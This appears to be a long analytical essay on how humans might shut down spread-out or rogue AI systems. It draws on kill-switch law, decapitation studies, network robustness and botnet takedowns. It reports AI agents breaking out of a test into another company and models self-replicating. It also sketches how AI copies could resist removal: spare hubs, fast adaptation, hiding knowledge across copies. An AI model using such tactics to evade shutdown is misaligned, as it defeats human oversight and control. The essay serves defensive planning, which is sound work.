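The government's position is probably weaker for open-weight models. Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, and suggests that Anthropic might plausibly have used this exemption. A developer that had published its weights for anyone to download would seem to have a stronger claim to the exemption. Even if the government won, its order would bind the developer and other identifiable exporters, but copies already abroad would keep running.

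Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's wider complaint that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would supply part of that framework. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, and the department would check by audit, inspection or other means. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

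The bill is not law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in a House committee, although Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before January. In September, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that a separate Senate bill had no timetable for a vote. President Trump's position is another obstacle. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that before the midterm elections he threatened to veto Democratic legislation if his party lost its majority, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

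Even if passed, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would cover only some of the deployments described above. It applies to a company that offers a model to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million. Most large developers that serve their own models and big cloud firms could meet this test. A small firm running the same model or someone running downloaded weights at home would not. The department would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available, so it might be able to widen coverage later.

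The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI's agents began their attack inside such a test, using an unreleased model. The government might therefore have had no power to order a shutdown in the best-known case of AI agents breaking into another company. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's agents finished their intrusion at Hugging Face only five days after reaching the internet.

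Both the export rules and the bill depend on finding a company to receive the order. No such company runs a copy on a hijacked computer, so the government would have to approach the computer's owner, who may not know the copy is there or may live in a country where the order has no force.

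## Removing leaders and hubs from organizations

Governments have often tried to end organizations that no legal order can shut down, such as rebel armies, terrorist groups and drug cartels, by killing or capturing their leaders. Researchers call this tactic decapitation. Its record gives some idea of what might happen if people could reach one important part of an AI system, or of a group of systems, but not the rest.

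### Why an organization may or may not survive

A leader may have skills that nobody else in the organization has. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) gives the example of the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist group in Sri Lanka that staged uprisings in 1971 and 1987. It relied on the planning and charisma of its leader, Rohana Wijeweera. In both conflicts, his subordinates failed to carry out his plans after the authorities captured him, and the government soon defeated the group.

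*Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) argues that terrorist groups have particular trouble replacing their leaders because the groups are violent, secret and held together by beliefs more than by pay. Followers who risk their lives often do so for a particular person. Secrecy discourages leaders from writing down how the group works, and fear of a coup discourages them from training a successor. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to take command. Even a capable successor may lack authority. After the West German authorities jailed Andreas Baader of the Red Army Faction, his successors never had the same control, and rivalries divided the group.

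Drug cartels are violent and secret too, but Price argues that drug money attracts a steady supply of new leaders. The cocaine trade carried on after a joint U.S. and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. A leaked U.S. Customs and Border Protection report from 2010 concluded that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan doubts that terrorist groups are so different. In *Article Review 15*, Jordan (2012) points out that some of them pay their members and that many have routines that outlast any one person. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, developed a bureaucracy even though its paperwork could help its enemies. Jordan's later book draws on more than 1,000 removals of leaders from 180 terrorist groups. According to a *Book Review Roundtable* (2021), the book attributes the resilience of some groups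 to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. A group with deputies and written rules can replace a lost leader, and one with local support can keep finding recruits and money in the meantime.

Local autonomy may also protect a group, because cells that already make their own decisions can continue without orders. Johnston doubts this because small cells that barely know one another have difficulty organizing large attacks. Jordan replies that this may be true of a group that has to break into cells after losing its leader, but that already decentralized groups withstand the loss better.

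Outsiders can be wrong about how decentralized a group is. Before U.S. forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, many analysts thought al-Qaeda no longer depended on him. Price notes that documents from his compound showed he was still heavily involved in planning operations.

### Why the main studies disagree

Jordan's first large study, *When Heads Roll* (2009), examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which terrorist groups lost leaders. It counted a removal as a success only if the group collapsed within two years. Jordan concluded that removing leaders was a misguided strategy. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that groups whose leaders had been targeted collapsed less often than other groups, which collapsed 70 percent of the time.

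One weakness of that comparison is that the police have more time to catch the leader of a group that survives longer. Suppose the police have a 20 percent chance each year of catching any group's leader, and that doing so has no effect on how long the group lasts. A group that lasts one year has a 20 percent chance of losing its leader, while one that lasts ten years has an 89 percent chance. The groups that never lost a leader would therefore include many that collapsed early for other reasons, and decapitation would appear to help groups survive.

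Price dealt with this problem by applying a survival model to 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. For each year, the model compares groups that have lost a leader with groups that still exist but have not lost one. Price found that losing a leader made a group between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long Price assumed the effect lasted. The simple totals also show the opposite pattern from Jordan's. Of the 131 groups that had lost a leader, 93 (71 percent) had ended by 2008, compared with 44 of the other 76 (58 percent).

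The effect was seldom quick, since only 40 of the 131 groups ended within two years. It also weakened with time. In one version of Price's model, losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by

e^(2.17 − 0.073t),

where t is measured in years. This gives 8.8 at the start, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty, by which time Price thinks there may be no real effect. Price sometimes treats t as the group's age and sometimes as the time since it lost its leader. The difference matters, because the formula could mean either that governments should strike young groups or that any group gradually recovers. Jordan adds that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it.

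Police may also find it easier to catch the leaders of groups that are already falling apart. To check for this, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as other groups, which suggests that losing a leader causes some of the damage. But there were few such deaths, and the result was only weakly significant.

Johnston approached the same problem by comparing successful attempts to remove rebel leaders with failed ones. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the study, governments often target a leader when a war is already going badly for them, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. But whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In 1916, for example, U.S. agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill.

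Johnston found 118 attempts to remove guerrilla leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed a leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since in an average year only about 9 percent of the campaigns ended and the government won about 5 percent. Johnston still expects removing leaders to work best as part of a wider campaign.

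Comparing successful attempts only with failed ones could mislead if failures made matters worse, for instance by angering the population, so Johnston also compared both with similar years in which the government made no attempt. Failed attempts had no clear effect, while successful ones still raised the chance of government victory by about 29 percentage points. Jordan objects that the groups in the failed cases may have lost leaders at other times, and would prefer a comparison with groups that never lost one. Jordan also notes that the data cover only top leaders, which may favor success, and end in 2003, so they leave out many later removals that did not destroy the targeted groups.

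The studies reach different conclusions partly because they measured different outcomes. Jordan's first study looked at whether a terrorist group soon collapsed, Price at whether it ended sooner than it otherwise would have, and Johnston at whether a government did better in a guerrilla war that year. The loss of a leader could therefore count as a failure by Jordan's measure and a success by the other two. Johnston's comparison gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but it applies to top rebel leaders whose forces a government was already fighting by other means.

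A single case rarely shows whether removing a leader changed an organization's behavior. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the longtime leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in September 2024. Hezbollah named a successor the following month and accepted a ceasefire with Israel in November. But Israel had also killed many other commanders, set off explosives hidden in the group's pagers and invaded southern Lebanon, so Nasrallah's death was only one of several possible reasons for the ceasefire.

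### Violence after the removal of cartel leaders

Johnston and Price mostly study conflicts between one organization and one government. Mexico's drug cartels fight each other as well as the government, so they are a closer match for several rival AI systems.

From 2006 the Mexican government prioritized capturing cartel leaders. Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, studied what happened after the government captured or killed 18 leaders and 119 of their lieutenants between December 2006 and the end of 2010. They compared killings in each affected municipality with killings in a "synthetic" one, a weighted average of places without such a capture. They chose the weights so that the average matched the affected municipality's killings over the preceding five and a half years.

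In the six months after the government removed a leader, homicides of men aged 15 to 39 were about 37 percent higher than in the synthetic municipality used for comparison. The researchers used these deaths as a stand-in for cartel killings because they matched the government's own count of cartel killings most closely. Homicides among everyone else were 34 percent higher. After six months, the researchers could no longer detect a clear increase in the same municipality, but homicides among everyone other than men aged 15 to 39 rose by about 30 percent in neighboring municipalities.

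Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened. But drug-related killings rose in neighboring places with a port, airport, rail hub or border crossing, which are valuable to traffickers.

Calderón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the violence. Members of the cartel may fight over who takes charge, and rival cartels may attack while it is weak. Local cells that no longer answer to anyone may turn to kidnapping and extortion, which would explain why more people outside the cartels died. A cartel may also attack the state as a warning, though the researchers had too little data to test this.

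The estimates for leaders come from only a few municipalities, but they have held up fairly well. According to FORRT, whose atlas records attempts to repeat published research, a team that reran the analysis reproduced 13 of its 15 claims. The other two failed on narrow criteria. One discrepancy was a sample size given as 19,306 in one place and 19,036 in another, which looks like a typing error.

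*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (Phillips, 2015) found that violence in Mexico fell briefly after the authorities arrested midlevel leaders, but not after they killed leaders or removed those at the top. In the longer term, violence rose as groups broke up and new ones took over their business. According to an overview by the Mexico Violence Resource Project, further splitting may not increase violence beyond a certain point.

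Fighting within a cartel followed a more recent arrest. In July 2024, U.S. agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel. By September, Zambada's followers were fighting a faction led by the sons of another founder, Joaquín Guzmán.

Price found that terrorist groups with rivals were 39 percent less likely to end than groups without them, possibly because rivals divide the government's attention or because competition forces groups to adapt. Groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end. If AI systems behaved similarly, several of them would be harder to eliminate than a single one, whether they cooperated or competed.

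### Hubs in a network

An organization can also depend on a person, machine or office simply because everything passes through it. Network researchers study this by drawing the parts of a system as points, called nodes, and the connections between them as links. A hub is a node with far more links than most.

In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, examined how military communications might survive a nuclear attack. In a centralized network, every station connects to one hub, and destroying the hub cuts them all off. A decentralized network joins several smaller hubs, so an enemy has to destroy more than one. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbors, so messages can take another route when some stations are gone. Baran's simulations showed that roughly three times the minimum number of links was enough to keep most surviving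 stations in contact even after heavy damage.

The table compares ten machines connected as a star, with one hub linked to the nine others, and as a ring, with each machine linked to the two beside it. It gives the size of the largest group that can still communicate after some machines are removed.

| Machines removed | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 8.2 on average | 9 |
| One chosen by an attacker | 1 | 9 |
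| Two at random | 6.6 on average | 6.2 on average |
| Two chosen by an attacker | 1 | 4 |

Removing one machine at random from the ten-machine star leaves the other nine connected nine times out of ten. One time in ten it removes the hub and leaves nine isolated machines. The largest connected group therefore averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1, or 8.2 machines. After two random removals, the star's largest group is on average slightly bigger than the ring's. But an attacker who knows which machine is the hub can break up the star with one removal. Splitting the ring takes two, and removing two opposite machines still leaves two connected groups of four.

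A network without a hub can still be fragile. The ring has only ten links, far fewer for its size than Baran recommended, so removing any two nodes that are not adjacent splits it.

Many large networks resemble the star more than the ring. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), studied "scale-free" networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few have a great many. In these networks, the share of nodes with k links is roughly proportional to

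k^(−γ),

where γ (gamma) is a constant that differs from one network to another. If γ were 2, nodes with 100 links would be one hundredth as common as nodes with 10. That is still far more common than in a network whose links were placed at random, where almost every node has close to the average number. Scale-free networks can arise when new nodes keep joining and tend to connect to those that already have many links.

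Albert and colleagues found that such networks tolerate random failures well, because most failures hit nodes with few links, but are extremely vulnerable to attacks on the best-connected nodes. In a map of the Internet from that period, removing about 3 percent of the nodes, chosen for their many links, was enough to break the network apart, according to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*. In a network of 10,000 machines, an attacker would have to find and remove about 300 of the best-connected ones.

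*Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) warns that experts know of several caveats to the robustness of scale-free networks, but that these have received much less attention than the result itself. For recovery, it matters especially that the basic calculation assumes nobody replaces a lost hub or adds links during the attack. The calculation also measures only whether the nodes can communicate, and a machine cut off from the others may still be running and able to do harm.

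### When the leader can be copied

If humans shut down the copy of an AI system that coordinates the others, another copy with the same abilities and goals can take over. It would not have to win followers' loyalty or spend years learning the job. The evidence from human organizations may therefore overstate what people would gain by removing a single copy.

Some of what a coordinator knows may still be hard to replace. Its recent plans, its passwords and its list of the other machines are not in the model weights, so a new copy would lack them unless the coordinator had saved them elsewhere. Human leaders keep such knowledge to themselves partly because they fear their deputies. Copies of one AI system might have less reason to fear one another, though they might still limit what each copy knows so that humans could not learn everything by seizing one machine.

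The human evidence could also understate the effect. Members of a cartel cell can find other work when their orders stop, but simple agents built to wait for instructions might do nothing, and others might keep repeating their last task. The outcome would depend on how the agents were designed, so studies of human groups cannot show which would happen.

How quickly a hub returns matters as much as whether humans can remove it. Al-Qaeda took about a month and a half to name bin Laden's successor. OpenAI's agents had a new way to exchange messages within two days of losing their improvised message board. If humans needed 30 days to find and remove each new hub, a group that took 45 days to replace its hub would be without one 60 percent of the time (45 of every 75 days), compared with about 6 percent for a group that took two days.

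A spare hub makes the attack harder still. If two of the ten machines in the earlier example were hubs, each connected to the other eight, removing one hub would leave the remaining nine machines connected. Humans would have to remove both hubs before anyone replaced the first. If they had an independent 90 percent chance of removing each hub, they would succeed 81 percent of the time.

A population of AI agents can still have a hub that it cannot easily copy, such as the company that runs its model. Some botnets similarly depend on a single server that issues commands. Before relying on removing such a hub to stop the agents, people would need to know whether the agents could manage without it. They could test this on systems they still controlled by disconnecting the coordinator and seeing how long the other agents kept working together.

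If humans removed the coordinator of one of the forty rival AI systems in the earlier example, the others might fight over its computers, much as rival cartels move in on a weakened one, and the fighting could harm people nearby. If a single dominant system lost its coordinator, no outside rival would be ready to take its place, so the result might be more like the end of a guerrilla war.

However, the dominant system could also break into parts that no longer act together. Each part would probably be weaker and less able to organize a large attack, as Johnston argues about scattered rebel cells. But people would then have to stop or bargain with several opponents instead of one.

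## Taking down botnets and keeping them down

Since at least 2009, police and security researchers have worked to stop botnets, which are groups of thousands or millions of hijacked computers that all run the same malicious program. An operator controls each computer, called a bot, remotely and usually without its owner's knowledge. The operator may use the bots to send spam, steal bank passwords or flood a website with traffic. In the simplest design, the bots receive commands from a central command server.

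A peer-to-peer botnet has no such hub. Each bot keeps a list of some other bots, called its peer list, and orders pass from one bot to the next. The botnet runs in many places but normally serves one operator, so the history of these botnets is better evidence about AI that has spread widely than about rival AI systems. Separate botnets have sometimes helped one another to spread, which provides some evidence about rivals too.

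### How defenders attack a botnet

Police can seize a botnet's command servers, or the domains (internet names) that bots use to find them. This works well when a few servers control many machines. In June 2026, the Dutch national cybersecurity center announced that it and the police had acted against 200 servers controlling at least 17 million infected devices, an average of at least 85,000 devices per server (NCSC, 2026).

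The bots are still infected after a seizure, and they keep trying to contact their operator. Defenders can redirect them to a harmless server, a method called sinkholing. The server gives no orders but records the address of every machine that contacts it, so internet providers can warn the owners. In a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders have to change the bots' peer lists so that they contact the sinkhole instead of one another. Defenders can also partition the botnet by cutting the links between bots until orders can no longer spread.

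Neither sinkholing nor partitioning removes the malicious program from infected computers. That takes security updates, antivirus software or work by each computer's owner, although defenders who capture the operator's servers can sometimes order the program to delete itself. Defenders may also need to have the operator arrested, who could otherwise build another botnet. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* names Pyotr Levashov as the main person behind the Storm, Waledac and Kelihos botnets. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but a third was running by that November. Kelihos survived until 2017, when Levashov was arrested and defenders took the botnet down again.

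### Peer-to-peer botnets in 2012

The most thorough comparison of these botnets is *SoK*, a 2013 study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues. *SoK* represents each infected computer as a point, with an arrow from one computer to another if the second is on the first one's peer list. Defenders attack the botnet by adding and deleting arrows. Sinkholing succeeds when every working bot has an arrow to a sinkhole and none to another bot that it can reach.

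The model shows that a botnet without a central server leaves police no single machine to seize, but its bots have to cooperate with strangers. They cannot reliably check who those strangers are, because that would require a trusted central authority. Defenders can therefore join the botnet by posing as bots. They usually cannot give it orders, since all the botnets active at the time accepted only commands carrying the operator's digital signature, but they can still interfere with which bots talk to each other.

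Rossow and colleagues tested this on all eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012, which belonged to four families.

| Family | Internet addresses counted in 24 hours | Resistance to sinkholing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | About 1 million | High | Bots rated their peers and kept the reliable ones |
| Zeus | About 193,000 | High | Bots blocked overactive addresses and had backup ways to reconnect |
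| ZeroAccess | About 1.4 million, in four of its seven networks | Low | New peers quickly displaced old ones |
| Kelihos | About 15,000, by a less complete method | Low | Defenders could replace a whole peer list at once |

Botnets that survived for a long time were not necessarily hard to disrupt. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families, but Rossow and colleagues found it fairly easy to sinkhole. Kelihos was also easy to sinkhole, although its operator changed the software so often that researchers had to keep studying it. Every botnet in the study was vulnerable to at least one kind of attack.

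The bots were also hard to count. A crawler asks a bot for its list of peers, then asks those peers for theirs, and so on. But many infected computers sit behind firewalls that block incoming contact, so a crawler cannot query them and may not find them at all. The researchers therefore also planted sensors, fake bots that waited for real ones to contact them. In the larger of Sality's two networks, the crawler found 22,351 addresses in a day and the sensor found 912,090. Cleaning every machine on the crawler's list would have reached only about 2 percent of those the sensor had seen.

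Counts can also be too high, because one computer may use several internet addresses in a day. The 193,000 Zeus addresses belonged to only about 140,000 computers. The total also kept changing, with up to 25,000 new Zeus infections a day.

The researchers regarded partitioning as a last resort, because defenders can rarely reverse it and, unlike sinkholing, it gives them no record of the infected machines. The researchers therefore isolated only single bots. Bots behind firewalls could not be contacted by other bots, so they could stay isolated indefinitely unless they had a backup way to reconnect. Reachable bots soon recovered because they were still on other bots' peer lists. An attack on the links has to cover almost the entire network, because if defenders cut off half of it and returned later for the rest, the first half would have time to reconnect.

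### Three botnets after their takedowns

Emotet, discovered in 2014, became a service that criminals hired to install other malicious software on victims' computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to servers run by the police, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They also seized its backups. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021) quotes a participant in the takedown who expected recovery to be "very hard" for the criminals.

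On April 25, the authorities went further and removed Emotet from all the infected computers at once, but it returned in mid-November, though the new botnet was still small. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet's operators therefore did not have to find their first victims themselves.

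TrickBot and Emotet had each installed the other before, so the two groups already had a business relationship. If forty AI systems had similar arrangements, removing every copy of one might achieve little as long as another could restore it. A rival would need a reason to do this, such as payment or a promise of the same service in return. People trying to regain control would therefore need to know which systems traded with each other before deciding which to attack first.

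GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer botnet that Rossow and colleagues had tested under the name Zeus, was a more technically difficult target for authorities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the botnet had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses. Bots that lost contact for a week could try to reconnect through 1,000 backup domains, which changed every week. Rossow and colleagues had warned that any sinkholing would be temporary unless defenders also dealt with these domains.

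GameOver Zeus was a hybrid botnet, with peer-to-peer communication between the bots and central servers behind them. On May 7, 2014, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk, Lincoln Daily News reported. At the end of May, defenders spread a false peer list through the network and took over the backup domains, whose names they had worked out in advance. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the operation, explains that they had to disrupt the operators' own servers at the same time so the operators could not regain control in the first few hours.

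In June, a government lawyer told a court that 350,000 computers were free of the Gameover Zeus botnet's control, according to the Associated Press (2014). By July, all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the government's server. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent. Prosecutors charged a Russian citizen, Evgeniy Bogachev, as an administrator of the botnet.

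Conficker shows how long infected machines can outlast a takedown. It appeared in November 2008 and spread by itself through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already released a fix. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how its bots tried to contact 250 new domains every day. The operators could send orders by registering any one of them, so a coalition of defenders called the Conficker Working Group had to register or block all 250.

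The coalition mostly succeeded, but in March 2009 it twice made small errors, and the operators reached part of the botnet. They installed a new version on it that tried 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates between bots. In April, those bots began selling fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought for $50 to $100.

This was a real case in which one unblocked domain could be enough to defeat the defenders. If each block had a 99.9 percent chance of working on a given day, independently of the others, all 250 would have held on only 78 percent of days. With 50,000 domains, all the blocks would practically never have held on the same day. The defenders' best hope was that the blocks were not independent, because a domain registry can block thousands of names at once.

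Even after the operators had lost control, the number of infections kept growing until about the end of 2010, because bots did not need orders to infect other computers. It then fell slowly. In the median country, the decline was

1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37 percent a year,

where 0.009 is the weekly rate. At that speed, removing 99 percent of the infections would take almost ten years. Six years after the defenders had blocked the botnet, nearly a million machines were still infected.

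Several countries had set up national centers to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these centers had no visible effect on how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how quickly they fell. Providers may have seen little reason to spend money on a botnet that no one controlled anymore. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others soon became infected again. Differences in unlicensed software use and general technological development explained 78 percent of the variation in countries' peak infection rates, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows.

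### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Recent operations have often struck several networks together. In November 2025, police disrupted more than 1,025 servers belonging to the Elysium botnet and two other criminal services, according to National Technology News' *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks*. They also arrested a suspect in Athens. The same international campaign, Operation Endgame, targeted three more malware services, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, in June 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*, reports that the authorities also froze money and cleaned infected websites.

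On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026) reports that the botnets had taken over more than 3 million devices, including cameras and home routers. Aisuru had supplied the first machines for Kimwolf in October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator two months after the takedown.

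Some operators now prepare for takedowns by setting up several channels for controlling their bots. Glassworm, which CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted in May 2026, had four. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* notes that one of them used public blockchain records, which defenders cannot take offline by conventional means. As with GameOver Zeus, closing one channel at a time would have left the others available.

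The longest-running target was Sality, a botnet that Rossow and colleagues had called extremely resilient. In 2012 they could find no way to remove its well-rated peers from the lists kept by bots behind firewalls. CrowdStrike did so on August 31, 2026, by exploiting the checks that had held the network together for years. Every 40 minutes, each bot checked whether the machines on its list were still responding. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the bots accepted any machine that was publicly reachable and answered correctly. When bots behind firewalls checked CrowdStrike's sinkholes, the sinkholes purged the real peers from the bots' lists.

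In *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, Martin (2026) reports that Tillmann Werner, who worked on both the 2013 study and the takedown, called the operation CrowdStrike's most complex botnet takeover to date. The police work went back to 2017. Sality consisted of two separate networks with incompatible versions and different digital keys, but they ran on the same underlying code, and one operation took down both. Separate networks that share a weakness may need only one method of attack.

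Sality had already shrunk greatly by the time of the takedown, probably because people replaced or cleaned old computers. It had infected up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), but only about 15,000 remained. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that 11 million devices were infected in total, but Europol's figure of 11 million refers to internet addresses over the botnet's lifetime.

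CrowdStrike says that Sality is no longer under its operator's control, and Kapko reports that the company considers the operation irreversible. However, the authorities announced no arrests, and Martin notes that the operator might try to rebuild. It is too early to know which of the 2026 takedowns will last. In early December, even the March takedown was less than nine months old, and Emotet had stayed away for almost ten months before it returned.

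### Suppression and eradication

A botnet is suppressed when its bots still exist but can no longer do what the operator wants, and eradicated when no infected machine remains. GameOver Zeus was almost fully suppressed by July 2014, although more than two thirds of the infected computers still had the program. Emotet came close to eradication in April 2021 but returned because its operators were still free and could install it again. Similarly, an AI system could return after every running copy had been removed if someone, or another system, still had a saved copy of its model weights and suitable hardware.

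Suppression can be enough for recovery if the remaining copies are harmless without outside direction. This was roughly true of Conficker once its operators had gone, although the infected machines were still vulnerable to other attackers. In late 2014, about 15 percent of the internet addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in Conficker's records. Asghari and colleagues also compared the addresses day by day, to reduce errors caused by machines changing addresses, and found an overlap of about 6 percent, which they still considered large.

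Someone also has to maintain the suppression for as long as the copies survive. If a block has a 1 percent chance of failing each month, its chance of lasting the ten years that Conficker's slow decline would require is 0.99^120, or about 30 percent. Early success can be misleading because people lose interest in cleaning up once the danger seems to have passed, which extends the period in which a mistake can revive the botnet. A few remaining copies can also rebuild a population when removal stops, as in the earlier calculation about regrowth.

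Suppressing AI agents could require more than breaking their communication. A bot that receives no orders mostly waits or repeats a simple task, but an AI agent can make its own plans, so people might have to deal with a thousand isolated copies separately. Isolation would still prevent the copies from combining their work, which could be enough if none could do serious harm alone. If one could, people would need to deny every copy the computers or network access it needed to act, or eradicate them all.

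### How AI copies would differ from bots

In practice, self-copying AI models differ from botnets mainly in the hardware they need. Conficker could run unnoticed on an old office computer. In the May 2026 test by Air and colleagues, AI models copied themselves across deliberately vulnerable machines, and even the smaller of those models needed a high-end graphics processor, as Min reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. Larger models need more. Most machines in the botnets described here could not run such a model at a useful speed, and those that could are expensive enough for their owners to watch closely. An owner might well notice a processor that was busy all night or a sudden rise in the bill for rented computers.

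A few AI copies on powerful machines could still direct simple programs on millions of ordinary ones. But the powerful machines would then resemble a botnet's command servers, so seizing them could disable much of the network unless each could take over from the others.

AI copies could also respond to defenders much faster than a botnet. Sality's bots behaved in 2026 as they had twenty years earlier, because the program spread by attaching itself to other files and its operator could not easily update it. Defenders had years to study it and could rely on its weaknesses remaining. Conficker's operators changed their methods within months and multiplied the number of domains by 200. A capable AI system might notice a sinkhole, warn its other copies and change how they communicate during the operation. It would also have no human operator whose arrest could prevent a new version.

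Adapting causes problems for the copies too. An updated Sality would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet. AI copies that changed their methods separately might likewise lose contact or stop trusting each other, and one system could become several. They would also need to tell real members from impostors, and the peer-to-peer botnets were defeated because they couldn't. A capable AI could question newcomers far more carefully than a Sality bot could, but defenders who had captured a working copy might be able to use it to answer the questions.

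## Chips, data centers, power and networks as a shared off-switch

AI models need much more powerful computers than botnets do, and few companies make or own such computers. Forty rival AI systems might have different goals, designs and operators, but they would all need chips, electricity and buildings to house the chips, and most would use a network connection. If humans could cut off one of these, they might stop all forty systems without finding every copy. This would be the common action in the earlier formula, and it matters most when there are too many systems to stop one by one.

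A chokepoint is a resource that many systems need and that few places or firms supply. The table compares four candidates.

| Supply | Who could cut it | When running systems would feel the cut |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Mainly Taiwan and the United States | After months or years |
| Data centers | Their owners, or the governments of the countries they are in | Within minutes or hours |
| Electricity | Grid operators and governments | At once, or when backup fuel runs out |
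| Networks | Many private operators in many countries | Within about a day, though isolated systems would keep running |

### Chips and data centers

Most companies that design AI chips pay another company to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) earned 72.5 percent of the world's revenue from this kind of contract manufacturing in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea earned 5.9 percent and SMIC of China 5.4 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that this was TSMC's largest share ever. These figures include chips for phones and televisions, so they do not show TSMC's share of AI chips. But TrendForce reports that demand for AI chips kept several of TSMC's most advanced production lines fully booked.

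A few companies also dominate chip design. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes data from the research group Epoch AI.

Stopping chip production would at first do little to AI systems already running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI mostly rents chips under long contracts, so the chips stay in use for several years. Most of the world's AI computing power also comes from fairly new chips. The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a year ago it was about 30 percent of what it is now. Ignoring retired chips, the other 70 percent comes from chips less than a year old.

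A halt in chip production would mainly prevent growth, leaving AI systems with nearly all the computing power they already had. If that power would otherwise have kept doubling every seven months, they would have half as much after seven months as they would have without the halt, and about 9 percent as much after two years. Rival systems could then expand only by taking computers from humans or from each other.

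Shutting down data centers would work much faster. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the cloud companies that rent computing power to them. Models from competing developers may therefore run on one firm's computers, and that firm could disconnect them all.

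Even if the five largest owners shut everything down, a lot of computing power would remain. Researchers measure it in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world had more than 15 million of them by January 2026. The 29 percent that the five firms do not own would come to more than 4 million. Epoch AI warns that its data do not cover every owner.

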